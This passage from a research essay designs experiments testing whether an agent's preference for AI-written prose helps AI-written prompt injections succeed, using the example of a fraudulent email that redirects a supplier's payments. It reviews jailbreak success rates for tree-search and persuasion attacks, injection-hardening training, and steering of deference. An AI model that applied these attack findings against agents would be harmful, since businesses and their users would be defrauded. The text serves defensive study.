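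Base models also seem worse at recognizing their own writing. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how uncertain Olmo 3 32B was about the next word when it read its own text and other models' text. The base version showed essentially no difference between the two. After SFT, the model was less uncertain on its own text, but only when that text appeared in the assistant's turn. DPO extended the effect to text outside that turn, and RL strengthened it. An email doesn't arrive in the assistant's turn, so a thief who used the same model to write one might benefit only after DPO. However, a model can recognize its own writing without preferring it.

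Studies of other biases disagree about which training stage matters most. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) swapped the tuning data between models and found that their cognitive biases depended more on the pretrained model than on the tuning data. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven base models with their chat versions and traced geopolitical bias to training after pretraining. In six of the seven, the bias shifted in the direction associated with the developer's country or region.

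Style preference and label preference may also arise at different stages of training. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports that base models almost never follow misleading cues that often sway their tuned versions. An AI label is also a cue, so label preference might appear only during instruction tuning, while a preference for certain prose could already exist in the base model.

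Preference training could then strengthen the preference for AI prose. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) measured how much a model's choice shifts toward particular brands when it is asked to recommend a brand rather than just name one. The shift existed in every base model and grew during DPO in all three training pipelines. In half of Olmo 3's preference pairs, the preferred answer comes from a large Qwen model and the rejected one from a much smaller model. Training on those pairs rewards the prose of a strong AI, although none of them includes human prose.

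### The patterns and what they would mean

The general-compliance account predicts that refusal and injection training will lower both favoritism and compromise, because both depend on how readily the model goes along with a text. The accounts based on trust in AI style or AI labels can also explain a joint fall, but unlike the general-compliance account, they predict that the authorship gap will shrink along with favoritism. If there is no link, the measures can move in any combination.

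| Change between checkpoints | Likely explanation | What follows for the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Favoritism and compromise both fall | Less trust in AI, or less compliance with everyone | Supports it only if AI-written attacks lose more of their success than human-written ones |
| Compromise falls, favoritism stays | More caution toward every sender | Favoritism is a poor guide to overall risk, but could still give AI attackers an advantage |
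| Favoritism rises with preference training, compromise falls | Training strengthens a taste for polished prose and separately improves resistance | Counts against favoritism as a predictor, and against a causal role unless the authorship gap grows |
| Only the authorship gap changes | A reaction to AI attackers that the favoritism test doesn't detect | Counts against a link between measured favoritism and compromise |

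A large change in favoritism with no change in the authorship gap would be the strongest evidence against the hypothesis, as it would be in the tests that change the system prompt.

Training against prompt injection could plausibly change only the gap. In SecPO's training, an attacking model writes the injections, so the hardened agent might learn to distrust commands in AI prose while still preferring AI-written product descriptions. Meta-SecAlign takes its hidden instructions from an ordinary dataset, so comparing the two hardened versions would help show whether it matters who or what wrote the training attacks.

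The researchers should again measure the gap in log-odds, because the gap in percentage points can shrink even if the agent favors AI prose as much as before. Suppose AI-written attacks succeed 40% of the time before hardening and human-written attacks succeed 30% of the time. If hardening cuts the human-written rate to 3% and AI prose keeps the same advantage in log-odds, the AI-written rate falls to 4.6%. The gap then shrinks from 10 percentage points to 1.6. At much lower rates, floor effects could hide the gap altogether.

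A single lineage can't establish the link, even if the two measures move together at every stage. Mathematical skill also tends to improve during training, so it might also rise as compromise falls. With *Coopshift*'s seven lineages, researchers could better test the link by checking whether preference training changes the authorship gap most in the models whose favoritism it changes most, though seven is still a small sample.

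### Why safety training isn't one dial

Measured safety doesn't rise steadily from one training stage to the next. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) gave harmful requests to twelve checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B and counted how often the final answer provided real help. SORRY-Bench and AILuminate are two collections of such requests.

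| Checkpoint | Unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe answers, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |

Instruction tuning brought most of the improvement, and DPO then made both branches less safe. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports a small drop in its last stage too, with the average safety score falling from 87.2 after DPO to 85.5 after RL in the 8B model, and from 89.0 to 88.3 in the 70B model. Numbering these stages 1 to 4 and using the number as the "amount of safety training" would therefore rank some less safe checkpoints above safer ones.

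Training for other skills can also change refusals. Latif and colleagues tested versions of Olmo 3 that went straight from the base model to RL. The unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench was 10.3% after training on instruction following, 25.7% after training on code and 35.1% after training on math. Turning on written reasoning in Qwen3, with the same weights, also raised the unsafe rate by 1.7 to 9.1 points, depending on model size, so every checkpoint should use the same reasoning setting.

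All of these figures measure how models respond to users who make harmful requests in a chat. An agent that refuses to explain fraud can still change a supplier's bank details for a fraudster. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) found that all 19 open-weight models tested on tasks with simulated tools scored poorly on safety, mostly because the agents acted at the first opportunity instead of checking. The developers' safety training may not have carried over to agents at all.

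A base model can't run the mailbox without help, because it continues text instead of following instructions. Chen, Wang and colleagues had to give their base models two worked examples before the models could act as judges, while the tuned models needed none. The examples may themselves change the preference. Some of the 61% of answers that made base Olmo 3 look safe may also have been useless rambling. A reasonable approach is to test the base model's favoritism by comparing the probabilities it gives to two options, and to start measuring compromise only after instruction tuning. The later checkpoints should get any examples the base model gets.

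The style of the model's own writing also changes. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) had base and tuned models continue the same human-written passages and found that the tuned models' text overlapped less with ordinary human text. If each checkpoint wrote the AI descriptions for its own favoritism test, its score could change because the descriptions had changed. All checkpoints should therefore judge the same texts, written by outside models. The researchers should also record which position each checkpoint chooses, since a habit of picking the first item could weaken during training and make a constant preference for AI appear to grow.

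### Newer models aren't always harder to attack

When checkpoints are unavailable, release order is an unsafe substitute, since using it means assuming that each new model has had more safety training. Tests of three Claude models in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) show why. The study used AI attackers to seek harmful answers to 7,826 requests. Two kinds of attack ran against all three models. In tree search, the attacker revises its prompt after each reply. In one-shot persuasion, it rewrites the request once, using tactics such as appeals to authority.

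| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, both attacks combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Attempts that got any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search success, counting only replies | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion success, counting only replies | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models, was the easiest to attack. Attacks on Fable 5 succeeded least often, partly because it often returned nothing. When Franco counted only replies, tree search worked about equally well on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, but persuasion's success rate still differed between the models by more than a factor of ten. Ranking models by tree search would therefore be a bad substitute for ranking them by persuasion, the kind of attack the hypothesis mostly concerns.

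The exact ratios are uncertain. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, and whether Fable 5.1 or Opus 4.8 did better depends on how many of the five AI judges must agree that an answer is harmful. Fable 5 did best at every threshold. The results concern chat answers, and every attack was AI-written, so they can't be used to measure an authorship gap. They also don't show how much safety training each model received, which is another reason not to infer the amount of training from the release date.

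### Adding safety data in measured amounts

Researchers can get a cleaner comparison by training the checkpoints themselves. They start with copies of one model, train each on a different amount of safety data, and keep everything else the same.

The released SFT version of Olmo 3 is a poor starting point because it has already been trained on 150,000 safety examples. Since the data are public, the researchers can remove those examples and repeat the instruction tuning from the base model. *Alignment Pretraining* reports that this stage uses about four billion tokens, or pieces of text. The *Olmo 3* technical report (2025) lists a training speed for the 7B model of 7,700 tokens per second on each graphics processor. At that speed, the stage would take about 144 processor-hours, which a university laboratory could afford.

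Each copy then gets the same number of further training examples. Safety examples make up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of them, and the rest are neutral. The neutral examples keep the amount of training equal, because more training alone might change a copy's preferences. Comparing the 0% copy with one that gets no further training shows what the extra training does by itself.

The same kind of author should write both the refusals and the neutral answers, at similar lengths. If an AI wrote the refusals and people wrote the neutral answers, the copies with more safety data would also be trained on more AI prose. Ordinary helpful answers aren't necessarily neutral, since they can teach the agent to do what it is asked. Answers to factual questions unrelated to the agent's job are a safer choice.

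The amounts of refusal data and injection data should be varied separately. Five copies of the model trained only on neutral data can serve as the baseline for both. Testing four higher amounts of each kind, with five copies per amount, adds 40 copies, for a total of 45.

The five copies at each amount differ only in their random seed, which sets the order of the examples and other random details of training. Suppose the favoritism scores of copies trained on identical data have a standard deviation of three points. With five seeds per amount and one kind of safety data, the researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a steady change of about five points between no safety data and the full amount. With one seed per amount, the change would have to be about 16 points for them to have the same chance of detecting it.

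Graded mixtures like this can work well. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained 297 checkpoints of Llama 3.1 8B on different mixes of data about political parties. After the first stage, mixes of 0%, 50% and 100% produced agreement scores of 0.00, 0.51 and 0.98. But after further stages, checkpoints with very different final mixes could end up with the same political preference, so the earlier training still mattered.

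The same training stage can have opposite effects on different starting models. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) applied DPO to pairs of answers written entirely by people. This moved the models' writing away from human text in all four settings when they had already been tuned on human answers, but closer to it in three of the four when they had not. A result from one starting checkpoint therefore needs repeating on at least one other.

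A pilot study should determine the total amount of safety data. Latif and colleagues made a small reasoning model much safer with only 30 distinct training prompts, so an experiment that started at several thousand might miss most of the change. The training attacks must also differ from the test attacks. Plaut similarly trained on half of the 144 tasks and tested on the other half, with a different AI evaluator for each half.

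The tests should give each copy legitimate requests as well as attacks. In Plaut's experiments, safer agents were consistently less helpful, and differences in safety accounted for 77% of the variation in helpfulness. Injection training could similarly make a copy less helpful in the mailbox, because a real supplier's change of address arrives in the same place as the thief's email.

Plaut's design also suggests a way to separate favoritism from compromise. Plaut trained models for safety, then for helpfulness, and measured how much of the safety gain remained:

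$$\text{persistence} = \frac{\text{safety}(S \text{ then } H) - \text{safety}(H)}{\text{safety}(S) - \text{safety}(H)}$$

Here $S$ is safety training and $H$ is helpfulness training. On average, 84% of the gain persisted. The researchers could calculate the same fraction for favoritism and for the authorship gap. If helpfulness training restored nearly all of the lost favoritism but the gap stayed small, favoritism would be a poor explanation for the gap.

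If both favoritism and the authorship gap fall as the share of safety data rises, and neither falls in the copies with neutral data, the safety data caused both changes. This does not show that the drop in favoritism caused the drop in the gap, because the researchers set the amount of safety data but did not set favoritism directly.

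## Does changing the favoritism change the compromise rate?

Changing a defender agent's favoritism and replaying the same frozen attacks is a more direct test than safety training. If favoritism helps AI attackers, lowering it should shrink the authorship gap and raising it should widen the gap.

Researchers have tried four ways to change how much a model favors a source: instructions, written reasoning, edits to the model's internal signals, and retraining. Most of the evidence concerns experts, retailers and news outlets, and only a little concerns AI authorship. The experiments show which methods might change favoritism, but none measured whether an agent then took a harmful action.

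### Telling the agent to ignore the author

The easiest intervention is to add a sentence to the system prompt, such as "judge each request on its merits, whoever wrote it". Simple instructions like this often fail. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* had models choose between articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets on each of 3,855 news events. Telling the models not to favor any outlet did little to reduce their preference for left-leaning and centrist ones, and sometimes increased it. Instructions that gave a specific criterion worked better. When told to prioritize price, GPT-4.1 Nano picked the cheapest seller of a product 70% of the time, up from 48.4%.

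Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, found a similar contrast. Five models chose between two products that met the same requirements, one from a retailer the model preferred and one from a retailer it avoided. The models picked the preferred retailer's product 69% to 96% of the time. Telling them that the retailer's web address had nothing to do with the price changed that rate by at most 1.3 percentage points. Telling them that the retailer they avoided was usually cheap lowered it by 7 to 23 points.

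However, the instruction that worked added an opposing belief without removing the preference. The equivalent for the mailbox agent would be a warning that AI billing assistants are often fraudulent. The agent would probably change fewer account numbers for them, but that would only show that agents heed warnings about fraud.

Song and colleagues also weakened the preference by adding a price that the listings had left out, which suggests that models use the source to guess at missing information. Supplying the missing information would ruin the mailbox experiment. An agent that knew the supplier's real account number would rely less on who sent the email, but it would also recognize the thief's account number as false, so a lower compromise rate wouldn't show that reducing favoritism had helped.

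Instructions can sometimes reduce favoritism. In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents personas and found that the agents accepted wrong answers more often from peers with similar personas. Telling GPT-4o to evaluate arguments only on their logic reduced this bias more than the study's two other prompts did. But the preference depended on personas described in the prompt, and another prompt may cancel such a preference more easily than one the model learned in training.

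Experimenters could also change what the agent's prompt says about the agent itself. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) tested whether the self-preference of GPT and Gemini models would follow the identity they were given, by telling them either their real identity or another model's. Deleting "you are an AI assistant" from the defender's prompt might weaken its preference for AI senders without changing the attack.

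Any such instruction may have side effects. *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion* (2025) reports that agents changed their beliefs more often when told to be open-minded, so a single sentence can make an agent easier to persuade in general. "Judge each request on its merits, whoever wrote it" could have the opposite effect, because it tells the agent to examine the request. A good control is the same sentence with "whenever it arrived" in place of "whoever wrote it".

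The researchers should then measure favoritism again, using choices instead of ratings, because an instruction could change what a model says about AI senders without changing how it treats them. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms, yet tended to delegate predictions to the algorithms even when the humans had performed better.

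### Asking the agent to reason first

In the experiment by Soffer and colleagues, written reasoning reduced both favoritism and overall conformity. The lower conformity probably doesn't fully explain the drop in favoritism. Averaged over all their types of group label, the model's odds of following a wrong majority without reasoning were about 2.4 times as high when the majority came from its own group as when it came from another group. Reasoning lowered that ratio to about 1.5.

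A model can reason correctly and still defer to a trusted source that is wrong. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) gave models medical questions along with a wrong answer endorsed by a "board-certified physician" in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*. In one case, Gemma 2 9B correctly worked out that a patient's bicarbonate would be low, then chose the physician's answer, which said it would be high.

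Written reasoning is therefore a sensible precaution, but a poor way to test whether favoritism affects the compromise rate. It changes the agent's accuracy, its resistance to compromise by anyone, and its favoritism all at once, so any of the three could cause a fall in compromises.

### Changing the model's internal signals

As a model reads, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called *activations*. *Activation steering* changes these numbers while the model runs and leaves its prompt and weights alone. To build a steering vector for label preference, researchers could run harmless emails through the model twice, signed once by an AI and once by a person, and average the difference in activations. That average gives a direction $v$, scaled to length 1. They can then remove some or all of the signal along it:

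$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h \cdot v)\,v$$

Here $h$ is the original list of activations and $\alpha$ is the dose. At $\alpha = 1$ the signal along $v$ is gone, and at $\alpha = 0.5$ half of it remains. This method requires access to the model's internals, so outside researchers can't use it on closed models such as Claude or GPT-6.

Studies of deference to experts disagree about how well steering works. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) built a vector from unlabeled correct answers written in expert and novice styles. Subtracting it made models less likely to follow a wrong answer labeled as a physician's, so a vector built from style changed the response to a label. If AI style and AI labels also share an internal signal, steering may not be able to test them separately.

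Joswin and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the earlier study, got a largely negative result with average vectors. For each question, they recorded how the physician's endorsement changed the model's activations. Adding that change to the activations for the same question without the endorsement reproduced 63% to 82% of the switches to the physician's answer. Adding the average change over all questions reproduced at most 7%, no better than adding a random vector.

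Part of that failure may be due to the test. The physician endorsed different answer letters on different questions, so averaging probably canceled the information about which letter to choose. But they also tried an average vector for the difference between a physician and a first-year student, on prompts where the student had already named the wrong answer. That vector also had a negligible effect, which is harder to attribute to the test.

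Kumar and Chopra had more success by removing an average direction for authority. On trivia, this cut Qwen3.5's agreement with wrong "verified sources" from 42.7% to 5.2%. The rate fell only from 59.9% to 44.0% for GPT-OSS and barely changed for Gemma 4. Steering can work, but its effect varies by model, so researchers have to check that it has changed favoritism in each defender before they run attacks.

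The steering study closest to testing favoritism toward AI authorship examined a model's preference for its own writing. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B choose between its own summaries of news articles and GPT-3.5's. Three other models decided which summary was better. Warning Llama about self-preference in the prompt corrected none of its unjustified choices. The table compares fine-tuning with two steering vectors built without telling Llama who wrote each summary.

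| Intervention | Unjustified choices of its own summary corrected | Justified choices of its own summary overturned | Correct choices of GPT-3.5's summary overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector from average differences | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Vector found by optimization | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% |

The 97% correction rate overstates how well the average vector worked, because a judge that always chose GPT-3.5's summary would correct 100% of the unjustified choices while also overturning 100% of the justified ones. The vector came close to that, so it mostly replaced a bias toward the judge's own work with a bias against it. Fine-tuning corrected only half as many unjustified choices but overturned far fewer justified ones.

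### Retraining on balanced choices

Song and colleagues ran the most useful experiment for this purpose. They trained three small models on 5,000 pairs of products, always rewarding the choice that better met the customer's requirements. Amazon supplied the better product in 50% of pairs in one version of the training data, 80% in another, and 20% in a third. They then tested the models on products that met the requirements equally well.

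| Training data | How often the models chose Amazon |
|---|---|
| Before this training | 54–63% |
| Amazon better in 20% of pairs | 18–25% |
| Amazon better in 50% of pairs | 50–52% |
| Amazon better in 80% of pairs | 78–83% |

The same method created preferences between invented retailers. So a model can come to prefer a source just because that source tends to appear with better answers in training, and rebalancing the data can remove the preference.

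For the mailbox agent, researchers could replace Amazon with AI authorship. They would create pairs of harmless requests or product descriptions in which one option is better on the facts, and make the better option AI-written in 20%, 50% or 80% of pairs. To change label preference, they would vary the label and keep the prose the same. The training should contain no attacks, bank details or suspicious senders.

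This design solves much of the specificity problem because every copy gets the same amount of training on the same task. If training makes the agents more careful or less capable, it should do so about equally in all three. The researchers can therefore compare the copies with each other and largely ignore how each differs from the original model.

The main uncertainty is whether the change in favoritism would carry over from shopping to email. Song and colleagues tested their models on further product choices, and a model could learn to treat AI-written listings evenly while still trusting AI-written payment requests. So the researchers should also measure favoritism with harmless emails, for example by asking the model which of two equally plausible meeting times to accept.

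### Checking that nothing else changed

An intervention on favoritism could lower the compromise rate by making the agent more cautious or less capable. Suppose attacks signed by an AI succeed 16% of the time, attacks signed by a person succeed 10% of the time, and the agent accepts 84% of legitimate requests signed by a person. These invented results show what different changes would do:

| What the intervention did | AI-signed attacks | Human-signed attacks | Legitimate human-signed requests |
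|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 16% | 10% | 84% |
| Removed favoritism that was causing the gap | 10% | 10% | 84% |
| Made the agent more cautious with everyone | 6.5% | 3.9% | 66% |
| Made the agent fail at half of what it tries | 8% | 5% | 42% |
| Removed favoritism that had no effect on attacks | 16% | 10% | 84% |

General caution reduces compromises the most, which a developer might welcome. But it doesn't support the hypothesis, because the AI attacker's advantage in log-odds is unchanged. The agents' responses to legitimate requests explain why compromises fell.

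Attacks that give no clue to who wrote them provide another check. For label preference, these are unsigned messages. For style preference, they could be bare forms containing only a supplier number and a new account number. If an intervention reduces the success of these attacks as much as it reduces the success of attacks in AI-written prose, it has probably changed something other than favoritism.

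A steering experiment also needs a placebo, an equally large change to the activations that shouldn't affect favoritism. Removing a random direction is too weak a placebo because activations usually contain very little signal along it, so removing it barely changes them. Two better placebos are adding a random vector scaled to cause the same total change and steering along directions for real but unrelated features.

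Kumar and Chopra's results show why unrelated features matter. They removed directions associated with a source's endorsement, a user's endorsement and the model's ordinary assistant persona, then measured how much the model's agreement with wrong answers changed.

| Model | Direction removed | Agreement with wrong sources | Agreement with wrong users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −69.6 points | −16.8 points |
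| Qwen3.5 | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| Qwen3.5 | Assistant persona | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| OLMo 2 | Source | −65.9 | −46.5 |
| OLMo 2 | User | −2.3 | 0.0 |
| OLMo 2 | Assistant persona | −70.1 | −6.5 |

In Qwen3.5, each endorsement direction mainly affected its own kind of deference, and the persona direction had no effect. In OLMo 2, removing the persona direction reduced deference to sources about as much as removing the source direction did. Without the persona comparison, the OLMo 2 effect would have seemed specific to the source direction. An authorship experiment could run the same comparisons with directions for AI labels, AI style and an irrelevant detail such as the day an email arrived.

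Tests of general ability are necessary and must be large. Kumar and Chopra detected no loss of accuracy on 300 general-knowledge and reasoning questions or 200 math problems, but their results couldn't rule out losses of roughly 6 to 14 points. They also didn't test whether the models still used *correct* information from sources.

Mammen and colleagues report steered results only for wrong endorsements, and that omission could matter a great deal. In their study, a small DeepSeek-R1 model answered 54% of a set of medical questions correctly. Its accuracy rose by 38 points when a physician endorsed the right answer and fell by 36 when the physician endorsed a wrong one. Steering that eliminated all deference to physicians would therefore lose about as much accuracy when the physician was right as it gained when the physician was wrong.

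Finally, the effect should depend on how much of the AI-label signal the researchers remove. As they remove a quarter, half, three quarters and then all of it, the authorship gap should shrink roughly in step with measured favoritism. If the rates don't change until all of the signal is removed, and then every rate drops sharply, the steering has probably damaged the agent. The researchers should use the favoritism test to choose the amount for the main experiment before they look at any attack results, because picking the amount with the best result exaggerates the effect.

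### What mediation analysis adds

Mediation analysis estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Here, the AI signature may raise the agent's trust in the email, and that trust, the intermediate step, may lead the agent to change the account number. The agent's general favoritism can't be the intermediate step because it exists before the email arrives. It affects how strongly the agent reacts to the signature.

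Suppose attacks succeed 16% of the time with an AI signature and 10% with a human one. If researchers could keep the AI signature but set the agent's trust to the level that a human signature produces, they might get 12%. The six-point gap then splits into two parts:

$$16 - 10 = \underbrace{(16 - 12)}_{\text{through trust}} + \underbrace{(12 - 10)}_{\text{by other routes}}$$

Four of the six points depend on trust. The other two might come from, say, a belief that AI systems have authority to change records.

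The 12% is hard to estimate. Researchers usually measure trust in each run, for example by asking a copy of the agent how credible the email seems, and estimate the 12% from the pattern across runs. This assumes that nothing else affects both trust and action. Assigning the signatures at random doesn't guarantee that, because trust also depends on other things. If some emails contain better arguments, they will both seem more credible and succeed more often, and the analysis may overestimate the effect of trust. This approach also assumes that the agent's answer accurately reports whatever drives its behavior.

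Steering can replace some of those assumptions with an experiment. Kumar and Chopra left the prompt unchanged but shifted the model's internal signal from the pattern for a verified source toward the pattern for a user. In three models, this removed 55% to 61% of the gap between agreement with a verified source and agreement with a user. Shifting the signal the other way increased agreement with users. They caution that the shift may change more than how the model represents the speaker. For the mailbox, the corresponding assumption is that the edit changes only trust in the sender, so mediation analysis needs the same placebos and legitimate requests as the main experiment.

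### How to read the results

The results would support the hypothesis most clearly if lowering favoritism shrank the authorship gap and raising it widened the gap, while human-signed attacks and legitimate human requests succeeded as often as before. If only raising favoritism has an effect, favoritism can cause compromises, but the agent's ordinary level may be too low to matter. If the gap becomes negative, the intervention has probably made the agent biased against AI senders.

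An intervention that fails to change favoritism can't test the hypothesis. This could easily happen, since simple instructions perform poorly. If compromises fell anyway, security would improve, but something other than a change in favoritism would be the cause.

If favoritism falls but the compromise rate doesn't, the interpretation depends on whether there was an authorship gap before the intervention. If AI-written attacks had a clear advantage and keep it even after the agent treats AI-written and human-written harmless emails alike, the measured favoritism didn't cause that advantage. If there was no gap, lowering favoritism couldn't have closed one, so raising it is more informative. A gap that stays at zero after a large increase in favoritism would count heavily against the hypothesis.

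A real effect can also be easy to miss in the overall compromise rate. In the example where favoritism caused the gap, removing the favoritism lowers the success rate of AI-signed attacks from 16% to 10%. But if only a tenth of all attacks are AI-signed, the overall rate falls from 10.6% to 10%, and a researcher looking only at that rate would probably conclude that nothing had changed.

A null result also means little if the experiment includes too few attacks. Without pairing, the experiment needs about 880 independent attacks with each signature, both before and after the intervention, to have an 80% chance of detecting that the six-point gap has disappeared completely. Detecting a fall to three points requires about 3,700. Replaying the same messages in every condition reduces these numbers, but a test using the tournament's 800 messages could still fail to detect an intervention that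 halved the AI attackers' advantage.
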